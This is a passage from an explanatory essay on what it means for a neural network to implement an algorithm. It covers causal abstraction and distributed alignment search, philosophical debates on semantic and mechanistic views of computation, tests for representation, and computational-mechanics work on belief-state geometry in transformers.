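So far the groups have consisted of whole units. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows why this is too restrictive, using a very small network that computes logical AND on two inputs, each 0 or 1. The hidden layer has two units, whose activations are the pair of inputs rotated by 20 degrees. The network adds these activations, subtracts 1.8, and outputs "true" if the result is above zero.

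The obvious algorithm keeps a copy of each input and then combines the copies. A unit-by-unit test can use (0,1) as the base, where the hidden units are −0.34 and 0.94, and (1,1) as the source, where the first unit is 0.60. If the first unit held a copy of the first input, patching in 0.60 would make the network behave as if both inputs were 1 and output "true". The patched sum is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network outputs "false" and the algorithm fails the test.

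But if the researcher first rotates the hidden layer back by 20 degrees, the two new coordinates are exactly the two inputs. Swapping the first coordinate and rotating the layer forward again gives an output of about 0.08, which is "true". Geiger and colleagues call the earlier failure spurious because it came from an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Rotating, swapping and rotating back is called a distributed interchange intervention.

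A rotation is an example of what Geiger and colleagues call a translation. A translation uses a bijection, a reversible one-to-one function, to replace a model's variables with new ones without grouping or losing anything. Setting one new variable may require changing several old ones together, so a translation changes which interventions count as simple. Geiger and colleagues therefore allow interventions that replace a variable's rule, as well as those that set the variable to a value. These interventions must still be modular. For example, interventions on two different variables must have the same result in either order.

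Their definition of implementation combines the two steps. A system L implements an algorithm H, relative to a class C of allowed translations, if some translation in C turns L into a model of which H is a constructive abstraction. The translation redefines the variables, and the abstraction then groups them. C might contain only rotations, all linear functions, or every bijection. The definition relates one causal model to another, so a claim about a brain or a chip must start with a causal model of that object. This step is easier for neural networks than for brains, because the network's equations supply the model.

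Bijections can't describe every arrangement of concepts that interpretability researchers suspect networks contain. In *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, Englberger and Dhami (2025) consider two concepts that lie along perpendicular directions in a plane, tilted relative to its axes. A rotation separates them, as in the AND network. But if the plane holds three concepts in three directions, no one-to-one map can give each an independent variable, because the plane has only two dimensions. Many researchers believe that large networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions, an idea called superposition. Englberger and Dhami propose a more general kind of map for such cases.

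### A circuit without the second comparison

Translation also allows cases that look much less like implementation. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a circuit called M*, which solves the same task with two intermediate variables. D₁, like B₁, is 1 if the first pair matches. D₂ depends on all four objects and is 1 if the final answer is "yes". C copies D₂. No variable in M* stores whether the second pair matches. For instance, the second pair is (0,1) in both (1,1,0,1) and (0,1,0,1), but D₂ is 0 for the first input and 1 for the second.

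Still, D₁ and D₂ determine the second comparison, since the second pair matches exactly when D₁ and D₂ are equal. Replacing D₂ with the result of that comparison is a bijection, because D₁ and the result together determine D₂. The translated circuit is exactly the original algorithm, with B₁, B₂ and C. If C includes this translation, M* implements the algorithm.

Many people would deny that it does. Grouping alone can't establish it, because the groups must not overlap, and B₁ needs D₁ while B₂ needs both D₁ and D₂. The interventions are also odd. To "set B₂ to match" in M*, a researcher has to rewire D₂ so that it copies D₁, because giving a variable a fixed value won't work. To set B₁ to "match", the researcher must hold D₁ at 1 and also replace the rule for D₂ with one that looks only at the last two objects. These operations have the right effects on the answer, but a natural objection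 is that the researcher has built the second comparison into the circuit instead of finding it there.

Geiger and colleagues take this objection seriously but deny that it counts against their definition. They grant that if a child solved the task by the method of M*, we might not want to explain her success by saying that she represents whether the two faces match. They attribute this reluctance to standards for good explanation, not for implementation. On their account, saying that M* implements the algorithm may be unhelpful, but it is true relative to a wide enough class of translations, because the rewirings give complete control over everything the algorithm describes.

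People who say that a network compares the second pair usually mean to rule out something like M*, but their claim doesn't do so if C is unrestricted. It does if C allows only linear translations. On 0s and 1s, no linear function of D₁ and D₂ equals 1 exactly when they are equal, so under that restriction M* does not implement the algorithm, although its circuit is unchanged.

### Searching a trained network

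A researcher testing a trained network doesn't know which of infinitely many rotations to use. Earlier methods tried one group of neurons after another, which took a lot of computing and could miss variables spread over overlapping groups. Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds a rotation by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment used to train networks.

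The researcher first writes down an algorithm and picks a layer. The search then takes a base input and a source input and rotates the layer's activations on both. It copies some of the rotated coordinates from source to base, rotates back, and runs the rest of the network. The algorithm specifies the answer the network should then give. If the network's answer differs, the search adjusts the rotation to reduce the difference. It repeats this process over many pairs of inputs. The search learns only the rotation, which is a way of reading the network, and leaves the trained network unchanged.

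Geiger and colleagues trained a simple feed-forward network on hierarchical equality until it solved the task perfectly, then asked whether it computes the two comparisons as intermediate steps. They found no exact match among sets of individual neurons, but using DAS, they found a rotation with an IIA of 100%. They concluded that the network truly implements the symbolic, tree-shaped algorithm. This is striking because an old argument held that the task needs a symbolic architecture, and nobody had built the comparisons into this network.

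Researchers still had to choose the number of coordinates to copy by trial and error. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version called Boundless DAS, which learns that number along with the rotation. This makes the search practical for larger models, and the paper applies it to Alpaca, a language model.

Even a perfect score does not establish what the network has computed by a given layer. In their other experiment, Geiger and colleagues used pairs of sentences that were identical except for one word, and a language model judged whether the first sentence made the second true. They tested for a variable recording whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal", and again found an IIA of 100%. But further analysis showed that this record consisted of two separate records, one of each word, so the network had represented both words in one place but had not yet computed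 whether one entailed the other.

For example, a network could copy the four objects unchanged into a hidden layer and then work out the whole answer in one last step. We can group the first two copies as B₁ and the other two as B₂. Replacing the first two copies with those from another input changes the answer exactly as resetting B₁ would, because the only thing about the first pair that affects the answer is whether its objects match. The IIA is perfect even though no comparison has taken place at that layer. This grouping satisfies the definition of constructive abstraction without any complicated translation.

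So researchers who claim that a network has computed a quantity by a certain layer also need to check whether the state they found splits into records of the things it supposedly compares. The state in the equality network did not split this way. Geiger and colleagues report that the network's two comparisons had become independent of the particular objects, which makes the case for the algorithm much stronger than the IIA alone would.

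### Whether the algorithm was there before the search

Some researchers go further and hold that a trained network already contains its own explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call this the Explanatory View Hypothesis in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that a network that does well on new inputs must have picked up regularities in its training data. Regularities make compression possible. For example, someone who knows a pendulum's equation and starting position doesn't need a list of its later positions. On this view, structure that reflects the regularities in the data forms inside the network as it learns, and the network's answer comes with an implicit account of how the network reached it.

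They call the ideal version of this account the "ur-explanation". It describes the network's behaviour on some range of inputs in terms of its learned internal structures. A researcher's explanation is explanatorily faithful to the extent that the intermediate values it gives for each layer closely match the network's own. This is stricter than behavioural faithfulness, which requires only that the outputs agree. For example, counting ones is behaviourally faithful to the small network, but nothing in the hidden layers matches the count.

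If the hypothesis is right, the network has a procedure for researchers to find before anyone proposes an algorithm, and a researcher can be wrong about that procedure even when every prediction about the network's outputs is correct. But the argument from compression only gives a reason to expect that a network which generalises has an internal organisation simpler than a list of its answers, not that this organisation divides into steps and variables a person would recognise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that networks sometimes memorise answers or rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms of networks that do generalise.

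Their definition of faithfulness also assumes a way to translate between the explanation's values and the network's. An explanation of the small network contains the value "differ", while the network contains (0,1), and whether these "closely match" depends on the translation. Read strictly, the definition requires a value at every layer, but the seven-variable algorithm has none for the second hidden layer, which the grouping leaves out.

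A different defence comes from philosophy of mind, in Ma and Kanai's *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026). They start from the premise that consciousness can't depend on how an outsider labels a system, and propose two criteria for a computational property that consciousness could depend on. First, the property must stay the same under any relabelling that preserves the system's dynamics, just as a triangle's angles stay the same when the x- and y-axes are swapped. Second, it must consist in an organisation of variables that constrain one another, and interventions must reveal that organisation. A lookup table that reproduces a system's answers fails the second criterion, because changing its intermediate states doesn't reveal the dependencies of the original mechanism.

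Ma and Kanai distinguish three things that critics such as Searle tend to conflate. The first is choosing labels, as when somebody reads the same series of voltages as Beethoven's Fifth or as stock prices. Ma and Kanai agree that nothing in the system favours either reading. The second is choosing the system's boundary, the variables to divide it into and the interventions to consider. The third is finding the level of detail at which the system's causal organisation is clearest. They think the system determines this level once the boundary, variables, interventions and a criterion have been chosen.

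Their main argument is that dividing a system into variables, unlike labelling it, can get the system wrong. Renaming "match" as "blue" throughout the equality algorithm changes no prediction. The claim that the fourth unit of the second hidden layer plays the part of B₂ does imply predictions, and three of the four in the table are false. The argument seems right, and it answers the objection that finding an algorithm is only labelling. It does not show that the system alone determines a single division. Ma and Kanai acknowledge that they have no principle internal to the system for choosing one, and that different criteria for the best level of detail can select different levels in the same system.

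Ma and Kanai's second criterion is also stricter than most claims about networks require. Influence runs in only one direction in a feed-forward network, so its units don't constrain one another as units in a recurrent network do. Ma and Kanai are concerned with consciousness, and they judge that a standard transformer does not meet the criterion across sessions. A transformer could fail the criterion in this way and still implement an algorithm within a single forward pass.

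*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) objects that this approach "merely relocates the abstraction from semantic labels to causal structure". The paper grants that a system's causal organisation doesn't depend on observers, but points out that physically different systems can share it, so it is still an abstraction from the physical process. If consciousness consists in a particular biological process, as the paper holds, this is a serious problem for Ma and Kanai. It isn't a problem for claims about algorithms, because an algorithm is supposed to be something that different machines can share.

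### Which translations to allow

The causal view now has a precise definition, except that it doesn't specify which translations the class C allows. If C allows none, the definition excludes the trained equality network, because its variables appeared only after a rotation. If C allows every bijection, the definition includes M*, and a 2025 theorem implies that under mild conditions every network then implements every algorithm.

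Most interpretability research uses linear translations, partly because each layer of a network begins by taking weighted sums of the previous layer's activations. A layer can therefore easily use any quantity that a weighted sum of those activations can recover. A translation that requires complicated calculations might find a quantity that the network could not easily use.

However, Geiger and colleagues cite cases in which the linear rule seems too narrow. Small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols stored them in "onion" representations, where a vector's direction gives the symbol and its size gives the position in the sequence, so no rotation separates positions that share a direction. One study also found a non-linear record of the board in a model trained on Othello, though later work bears on whether it is really non-linear. Geiger and colleagues know of no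 causal variable with a non-linear form in a pretrained large language model. These models may not have such variables, or researchers may have missed them because they have mostly looked for linear ones.

The interventionist account of causation doesn't give a reason to allow only linear translations either. On this account, causal explanations are valuable because they give control and correct answers to questions about what would have happened, and a strange bijection provides both. Geiger and colleagues accept this and keep the definition open. They think the right limits depend on what an explanation is for, and may differ between brains and artificial networks or between tasks. Researchers who want to predict how a network will handle unfamiliar inputs, for instance, should prefer variables native to how it works, since a contrived translation may hold only for the inputs used to construct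 it.

This makes computation depend on an observer again, as Searle argued, but only through the choice of C. It is still disputed whether anything better than convenience can guide that choice. Some philosophers think the right translations are those that are consistent with what the internal states represent. If so, causal organisation is only part of what makes a system compute.

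## The view that computation also needs content or purpose

Even a strict causal definition can allow two descriptions of the same device. Shagrir gives the example of an electrical gate with two inputs and one output, each of which can be at a low (0–3 volts), medium (4–6) or high (7–10) voltage. The gate outputs high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. To describe it as a logic gate, someone has to decide which voltages count as 0 and which as 1. If low and medium count as 0 and high counts as 1, the gate computes AND, because its output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If low counts as 0 and medium and high count as 1, it computes OR, because its output is 1 whenever at least one input is 1.

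| Inputs (in either order) | Output | If medium counts as 0 | If medium counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, medium | medium | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, low | medium | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| medium, medium | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| medium, low | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |

This example is much harder to dismiss than Putnam's rock, because each label covers a single range of voltages and both descriptions hold for every input the gate could receive. Shagrir points out that both also meet Chalmers's conditions for implementation. Making the system more complicated doesn't remove the ambiguity. Shagrir combines this gate with another three-level gate, which computes either "exactly one input is 1" or OR, depending on the grouping. The pair adds two binary digits under one grouping and is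 just two OR gates under the other. Philosophers call this the indeterminacy of computation, meaning that one fixed causal structure supports several computational descriptions equally well.

In *Rejecting the Received View*, Dewhurst discusses a simpler case from the philosopher Mark Sprevak. A gate outputs 5 volts if both inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. It computes AND if 5 volts means 1, and OR if 0 volts means 1. Switching between these descriptions only swaps the labels, like relabelling the lights on the half adder. The two descriptions of Shagrir's gate also differ in which voltages count as the same value.

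### Which activations count as the same value

The same question arises for a ReLU unit. Suppose a hidden unit adds two inputs, each 0 or 1, so that its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The unit computes AND if we count an activation of 1 as the same value as 0, and OR if we count it as the same value as 2.

The network's structure fixes how each later unit responds to the activation, but this doesn't settle whether the original unit computes AND or OR, because later units can group the activation's values differently. Suppose one unit in the next layer subtracts 1 from the activation and then applies ReLU. For activations of 0, 1 and 2, it gives 0, 0 and 1, so it groups 0 with 1, which favours AND. Another unit in that layer might copy the activation and keep all three values distinct. If the output unit then subtracts twice the first unit's activation from the copy, it gives 0, 1 and 0. This groups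 0 with 2, which matches neither AND nor OR.

Sometimes the structure does determine which cases have the same value. In the thirteen-unit network, the output is 0 both when the two pairs match and when they both differ, so nothing that reads the output could treat those cases differently. A single matching pair gives 0.01, but a program that rounded the output to one decimal place would treat that as 0 too. The next layer therefore determines which differences are lost, but not which of the remaining differences count as differences in value.

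### Content as the deciding factor

One answer, from the semantic view of computation, is that values are the same when they represent the same thing. The view's slogan is Jerry Fodor's "no computation without representation". A representation is a state that is about something, and its content is what it is about. As Shagrir reports, Fodor wanted to separate systems that compute, such as adding machines, from systems whose behaviour merely fits a mathematical function, such as the solar system. But Fodor thought content mattered only to whether a system computes, and that the system's formal properties determined which computation it carries out.

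Shagrir thinks content matters to both. He argues that when people classify a device that implements several automata, they usually count only one of them, and which one depends on what the device is doing at the time. The device's voltages support all the automata equally, so they can't explain the choice. Shagrir proposes that content does. If his gate is inside a sensor where low and medium outputs stand for apples and high outputs for oranges, the gate computes AND. If someone moves the sensor to a place where medium outputs also stand for oranges, the gate computes OR. Replacing apples and oranges with green and red would not change the computation, because the output levels would still fall into the same groups.

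Sprevak gives a different argument for the semantic view. People may say that an electrical machine and one that uses marbles compute the same function, and he thinks they can say so only because the signals and the marbles represent the same things. Michael Rescorla has defended a version of Shagrir's argument, but according to Shagrir, Rescorla applies the semantic view mainly to cognitive science and accepts that much of computer science does without it.

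The semantic view affects how to group hidden states in the thirteen-unit network. When the faces in the second pair differ, the third and fourth units of the first hidden layer are at either (1,0) or (0,1). These two states count as one value if both mean "the faces differ", but as two if one means "only the first face is smiling" and the other means "only the second is". The semantic view therefore gives a reason to allow some translations between network and algorithm and reject others, which the causal definition did not.

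In *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer*, Maley (2022) tries to turn a view of this kind into an empirical test. On his account, a physical system computes if it manipulates representations through a mechanism sensitive only to the properties that do the representing. A digital computer might store 86 as 01010110, with five volts for each 1 and zero volts for each 0. Changing those voltages can be part of a computation, but warming the circuit can't. Maley's biological example is a moth whose nerve cells fire faster as the sound of a bat gets louder. The moth's nervous system uses the firing rate to choose between steering away and erratic evasion. Lifts and light switches don't compute on this account, even though they implement simple automata, because their states represent nothing. Maley stresses that the brain could turn out not to compute.

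Artificial networks easily pass the mechanism part of the test, since each layer responds to the size of the previous layer's activations and not to the temperature of the chip. Whether they compute then depends on whether their activations represent anything, and Maley doesn't offer a theory of that. His account adds an option that the AND/OR puzzle leaves out. In an analog computer, a single component at 86 volts can represent 86, so every difference in voltage can be a difference in value. If the ReLU unit that adds its inputs represents how many are on, it is counting, and nobody needs to group its activations.

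### Function without content

Gualtiero Piccinini agrees that computation requires more than causal structure, but he thinks it requires a purpose rather than content. On his mechanistic account, a system computes if it has the function of manipulating vehicles, which are states that carry values, according to a rule. "Function" here means purpose, as pumping blood is the function of a heart. A rock has no such function, so it doesn't compute. In digital computation, Dewhurst explains, the vehicles are strings of digits, and two states are the same digit if the system's processors treat them the same way. If a program instructs a machine to repeat an action until P is TRUE, the machine only has to stop when a component reaches a certain physical state, and that state needn't refer to anything outside the machine.

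Philosophers who take this approach disagree about Shagrir's gate. Dewhurst and Dimitri Coelho Mollo avoid choosing between AND and OR by holding that the gate's computation is the full pattern of low, medium and high, and that AND and OR are interpretations people add. But suppose a factory makes sensors that all do the same job by computing AND, and some turn out to have a third voltage level that nobody had noticed. Shagrir thinks we would still say that all the sensors carry out the same computation, but on Dewhurst and Coelho Mollo's view they don't. Coelho Mollo accepts that result, while Dewhurst calls it a serious issue and says he is unsure how to respond.

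The problem is worse for neural networks, whose activations can take an enormous number of values. If every difference in how a network processes its activations counted as a difference in computation, hardly any two networks would compute the same thing. The thirteen-unit network and the trained network of Geiger and colleagues couldn't share an algorithm, even though interpretability researchers hope to discover that different networks share algorithms.

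Piccinini accepts that a gate can compute AND in one setting and OR in another, but he thinks its connections to other parts determine which one it computes. These parts might be a keyboard and a display in a computer, or sense receptors and muscles in an animal. On this view, if a high output moves an arm while low and medium outputs leave it still, the gate computes AND. Shagrir replies that medium outputs might, on closer inspection, move the arm a little. Whether to group them with low or high outputs then depends on whether a small movement counts as a movement, which the connections alone don't settle. He allows that an account that also covers what the arm does in the world might settle every case without mentioning content, but he says nobody has shown that it would.

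Shagrir also describes a case in which content and function support different descriptions. Medium and high outputs both stand for oranges, but only high outputs move the arm. He argues that we would use the OR description, which matches the content, to explain how the system sorts fruit. But he doesn't deny that the AND description might explain the arm's movement. The right description therefore seems to depend on what someone is trying to explain, so the case doesn't show that content always decides it.

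### Whether content brings the observer back

Dewhurst objects more generally that the semantic view makes computation depend on an observer again. He adapts Daniel Dennett's example of a vending machine built to take American quarters. The machine also accepts Panamanian quarter-balboas, which have the same size, shape and weight, and either coin puts it in the same internal state. Which coin that state represents depends on things outside the machine, such as the country it is in and the coins it usually receives. Dewhurst concludes that the state's content is relative to an external observer. If content determines what a system computes, then computation is observer-relative too. Searle had argued that computation in general is observer-relative, whereas Dewhurst hopes to show that only representation is.

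The example shows that content depends on something outside the machine, which is a weaker claim than the conclusion that content depends on an interpreter. Where the machine stands and which coins people put into it are facts about its surroundings, and they would be the same if no one ever wondered what the internal state represented. Dewhurst acknowledges that he has only begun an argument.

Shagrir replies that computation only needs to be partly objective. Which automata a laptop implements doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation, even if its users determine what its states represent. The content of brain states may not depend on anyone's interpretation either. He adds that Piccinini's account faces a similar problem, since a laptop has its function only because of its designers' and users' goals. Both accounts therefore have to refer to people when the computer is an artefact. The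 hidden layers of a trained network are the difficult case, because they are part of an artefact but nobody assigned them any content or function.

### Testing whether a hidden state represents something

If computation requires content, researchers need a way to tell whether a hidden state has any. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding proposes three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property of the input. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible, at least in principle, for the activations to misrepresent the property. She offers these as widely accepted building blocks for a theory of representation and doesn't claim that they are strictly necessary and sufficient.

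She also proposes a test for each. For the first, researchers check that a probe can predict the property on new inputs. For the second, they alter the activations to make probes' predictions of the property less certain, while disturbing other information as little as possible, and see whether the output gets worse as expected. For the third, they take an input on which the system failed, alter the activations so that probes predict the property correctly, and see whether the output improves.

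Geiger and colleagues apply these conditions to B₂, the variable for the second comparison in the hierarchical equality algorithm. We can also test the network itself. The third and fourth units of the first hidden layer add up to 0 whenever the second pair matches and 1 whenever it differs, so they carry information about the second comparison. To test whether the network uses this information, we can change the two activations so that their sum is always 0.5, so a probe can't use it to determine whether the second pair matches. If the first pair matches, the output is now 0.5 − 0.495 = 0.005, which means "no". If the first pair differs, the output is 0, which means "yes". The answer no longer depends on the second pair, and the network is right on only eight of the sixteen inputs, which shows that it was using the information.

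The same two units also carry information that the network doesn't use. When the second pair differs, a probe could decode from these units which of the two objects is the 1, but swapping the units' activations never changes the output. By Harding's standard, the network therefore doesn't represent this information. Barez and colleagues warn that activations can contain such leftovers from earlier processing.

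This network can misrepresent its input, as the third condition requires, but only when someone interferes with it. On the input (1,1,1,1), both pairs match and the right answer is "yes". If someone forces the fourth hidden unit to 1, the network answers "no", as though the second pair differed. Setting the unit back to 0 corrects the answer. But calling the forced state wrong assumes that the units are supposed to track the second pair. Harding takes this standard from the task, which she stipulates as a set of inputs together with a measure of how good each output is. She does this to avoid settling whether a network's states mean anything independently of people.

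*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects this reliance on a chosen task as unsuitable for a general account. It also drops the third condition, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone don't explain anything. Harding keeps the condition because researchers often want to explain why a model failed. In her example, the language model BERT judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher attributes the error to BERT representing "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher could test this by altering the activations so that probes identify "waltzes" as a noun, then checking whether BERT becomes more likely to accept the sentence. The researcher's explanation would be hard to state without some notion of error.

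The three tests don't always determine what a network's activations represent. In the version of the task with smiling and frowning faces, two faces have the same expression exactly when an even number of them are smiling. Every input with one of these properties also has the other, so the hidden units carry information about both and the network uses both in the same way. Harding accepts that when researchers can't alter the information about one property without altering the information about another, there may be no fact about which property the activations represent.

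### Whether training supplies a purpose

Training may give a network's internal states a purpose without anyone having to assign one. Some theories of mental content find purpose in a state's history, with Ruth Millikan appealing to evolution and Fred Dretske to learning. Roughly, a state is supposed to indicate something if the organism has that state because it indicated that thing in the past. Training a network is similar in some ways. It reduces the loss, a measure of how bad the network's outputs are, so the network has its final weights partly because earlier versions gave good answers. Harding draws on Nicholas Shea's idea of a task function, a robust behaviour that selection or learning has stabilised. She notes that task functions are easier to specify for networks than for animals, because engineers write down what they are optimising.

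But a modern language model goes through several kinds of training with different objectives, and people then use it for tasks that none of that training covered. Harding doubts whether learning from examples in a prompt counts as a stabilising process. The training objective may also not suit the claim a researcher wants to make. If a model trained to predict text completes a sentence with a popular misconception, it has made a mistake about the world, but it may have predicted the text well. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a forum post, argues that a language model which predicts the next tokens well isn't misrepresenting anything "by its own lights".

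Hidden states raise a further problem because the loss usually depends only on the outputs. On the equality task, a network that compares the pairs and one that counts the 1s would have the same loss, so training can't directly determine what any hidden unit is for. A defender could say that a hidden unit gets its purpose from its contribution to the answers, as a heart valve does from its contribution to pumping. That seems reasonable, and it would explain why forcing the fourth unit to 1 produces an error. But it wouldn't decide between "same expression" and "an even number of smiles", since a unit that tracks either makes the same contribution.

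Dretske's attempt to build representation out of information faces a related difficulty, which *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) locates in the learning period. In the best-known version of the problem, an animal learns to respond to cows and later responds to a horse on a dark night. This looks like a mistake, but the animal would have responded to such a horse during the learning period too, if it had met one. The state it acquired may therefore have indicated "cow, or horse in the dark" from the start, in which case its response to the horse isn't a mistake.

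### A network that is nearly right

Saul Kripke made a similar point about machines in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose an adding machine gives wrong answers for some large numbers because a gear slips. We could say that it adds but sometimes malfunctions, or equally that it correctly computes another function, which agrees with addition except on those numbers. The machine's dispositions (what it would do in every possible situation) don't settle which description is right, because they include its disposition to slip. To call the slip a malfunction, we have to appeal to something beyond them, such as what the designer intended.

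Changing one weight in the thirteen-unit network creates the same problem. If we change the weight from the fourth input to the fourth hidden unit from 1 to 0, that unit no longer responds when the second pair is (0,1), and the rest of the network processes the pair as a match. For example, the network outputs "yes" on (1,1,0,1). It is wrong on the four inputs that end in (0,1) and right on the other twelve.

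We could say that this network still compares the two pairs but misrepresents (0,1) as a match, or that it implements a different algorithm without errors. In that algorithm, B₂ is 0 if the second pair is (1,0) and 1 otherwise, and everything else stays the same. Both descriptions are compatible with all the weights and with the result of every intervention. On the causal definition, though, the network implements only the second algorithm exactly. Geiger and colleagues conclude more generally that, for states in the middle of a network, misrepresentation seems possible only if we sometimes prefer a less accurate causal description to a more accurate one.

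They suggest two reasons for doing so. The first is that the simpler algorithm may better predict what the network will do in new situations. That is often a good reason, but it doesn't help much here, because "0 only for (1,0)" is about as simple a rule as "1 if the two match". The second is that a larger system may treat the wrong answers as errors and tend to correct them. Training could be such a system. If engineers are training the network on hierarchical equality, the four answers increase the loss and so count as mistakes. But engineers could also train a network on a task for which those four answers are correct, and end up with the same weights. If training determines what a network is supposed to do, one of these networks makes mistakes and the other doesn't, and nobody could tell which was which by examining them.

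## The view that computation is the storage and use of predictive information

Content and purpose both depend on something outside the network, such as what its inputs stand for or what its engineers were training it to do. The physicist James Crutchfield developed a definition of computation that needs neither. In *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017), he calls the way a system stores and processes information its "intrinsic computation". His theory, computational mechanics, describes how much information about its past a system stores, how it organises that information, and how fast it produces new information. The theory applies even to systems that nobody designed or uses, such as the type of molecule studied in *Intrinsic computation of a Monod-Wyman-Changeux molecule* (2017).

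### Causal states

Computational mechanics treats a system as a source of symbols and groups its possible pasts by what they imply about its future. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for everything that could follow:

```
past ~ past′   if and only if   Pr(future | past) = Pr(future | past′)
```

The name is a little misleading, because the definition involves only probabilities and no interventions.

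Suppose a source prints 0s and 1s and has two hidden states, A and B. In A, it either prints 0 and stays in A or prints 1 and moves to B, with equal probability. In B, it always prints 1 and returns to A. The number of 1s between two 0s is therefore even. After 0 or 0110, the source must be in A, and the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so these two pasts belong to the same causal state. After 01 or 0111, the source must be in B, and the next symbol must be 1, so these two pasts belong to a different causal state. Once a 0 has appeared, the causal state depends only on whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is even or odd.

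The causal states and the transitions between them form the source's ε-machine (epsilon-machine). The statistical complexity is the average information needed to record the causal state. *Synchronization and Control in Intrinsic and Designed Computation* (2010) shows how to calculate it from the ε-machine. This source spends two-thirds of its time in A and one-third in B, so its statistical complexity is 0.92 bits. It produces one bit of new information per symbol in A and none in B, which averages 0.67 bits per symbol.

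Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, proved that the ε-machine is the unique smallest representation that allows the most accurate forecasts. *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* describes any other optimal predictor as a disguised version of the causal states, and calls statistical complexity an objective property of the system. The probabilities determine the groups here, whereas Putnam could group the rock's states however he liked. People still have to choose which symbols to record. Someone who records low, medium and high outputs from Shagrir's gate as three symbols may get different causal states from someone who records low and medium as the same symbol.

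### Updating a belief

Someone who starts watching the source partway through doesn't know which state it is in, and can only assign a probability to each. We can write this belief as a row of numbers, η = (probability of A, probability of B). For each symbol x, a matrix T(x) gives the probability that the source prints x and moves from one state (the row) to another (the column):

```
T(0) = | 0.5   0 |        T(1) = | 0   0.5 |
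       | 0     0 |               | 1   0   |
```

After seeing x, the observer should change the belief from η to

```
η′ = η T(x) / (η T(x) 1)
```

where **1** is a column of ones. The denominator is the total probability of x, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

At the start, the best belief is (2/3, 1/3), the share of time the source spends in each state. If the first symbol is 1, then ηT(1) is (1/3, 1/3), and dividing by its sum, 2/3, gives the new belief (1/2, 1/2). After another 1, the belief returns to (2/3, 1/3). It alternates between these two values until a 0 appears, which makes it (1, 0), and from then on the observer always knows the state.

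Even a predictor that knows exactly how a source works therefore has to infer the source's current state. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) reasoned in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* that a transformer trained to predict the next symbol should also learn to infer this state, and that its activations should reflect the resulting beliefs.

Shai and colleagues explain why such a transformer should keep more information than it needs to predict the next symbol, using the example of a source that repeatedly prints 0, then 1, then a random 0 or 1. After 01, the next symbol must be the random one. After 10, it is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The next symbol has a 50% chance of being 1 in both cases, but the symbol after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has a 75% chance of being 1 in the second. A predictor that treated the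 two pasts alike would therefore make worse predictions one step later.

### A fractal in the activations

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer, with 64 numbers in its residual stream, on a source called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three symbols. At each step, the source stays in the same state with 90% probability and moves to each of the other two with 5%. It then emits the symbol matched to its new state with 85% probability and each of the other symbols with 7.5%. No symbol reveals the state with certainty, so the belief about the state keeps changing. Each belief consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so we can draw it as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. The points that the update rule can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

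The researchers ran the transformer on every possible input and used linear regression to predict the correct belief b from the activations a, as b ≈ Wa + c, where W is a matrix and c is a list of constants. The regression found a plane in the 64-dimensional space where the activations formed the predicted fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. The fractal emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when the researchers fitted the regression to 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they randomly shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression mapped every input to the centre of the triangle.

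Mess3 can't show that the transformer stores more than its next forecast, because beliefs that are far apart in the triangle also give very different forecasts for the next symbol. Shai and colleagues therefore trained another transformer on a source that outputs two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. This source has 36 possible beliefs, many of which give the same forecast for the next symbol. The distances between the transformer's representations of these beliefs fit the distances between the beliefs themselves (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) much better than they fit the distances between next-symbol forecasts (R² = 0.31). The geometry of the beliefs appeared only when the researchers combined the activations from all the layers.

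These results are good evidence that the researchers didn't just read the pattern into the network. Like researchers who use DAS, Shai and colleagues fitted a map, but they had calculated the target from the source alone, and their map had only 195 adjustable numbers for more than 50,000 ten-symbol inputs, so the fit could easily have failed. They mention a hand-built network that solves the three-bit task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

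*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) also tested the prediction that a transformer would keep separate beliefs about independent sources. The experiment combined five such sources into one stream of symbols. A single belief about all five would vary in 242 dimensions, whereas separate beliefs would need only 10. After training, about 10 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the transformer's activations. When the sources weren't fully independent, transformers still started with separate beliefs, even though this made their predictions worse. What a network stores therefore depends on how it learns as well as on what the best possible forecast requires.

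### Whether the network uses the beliefs

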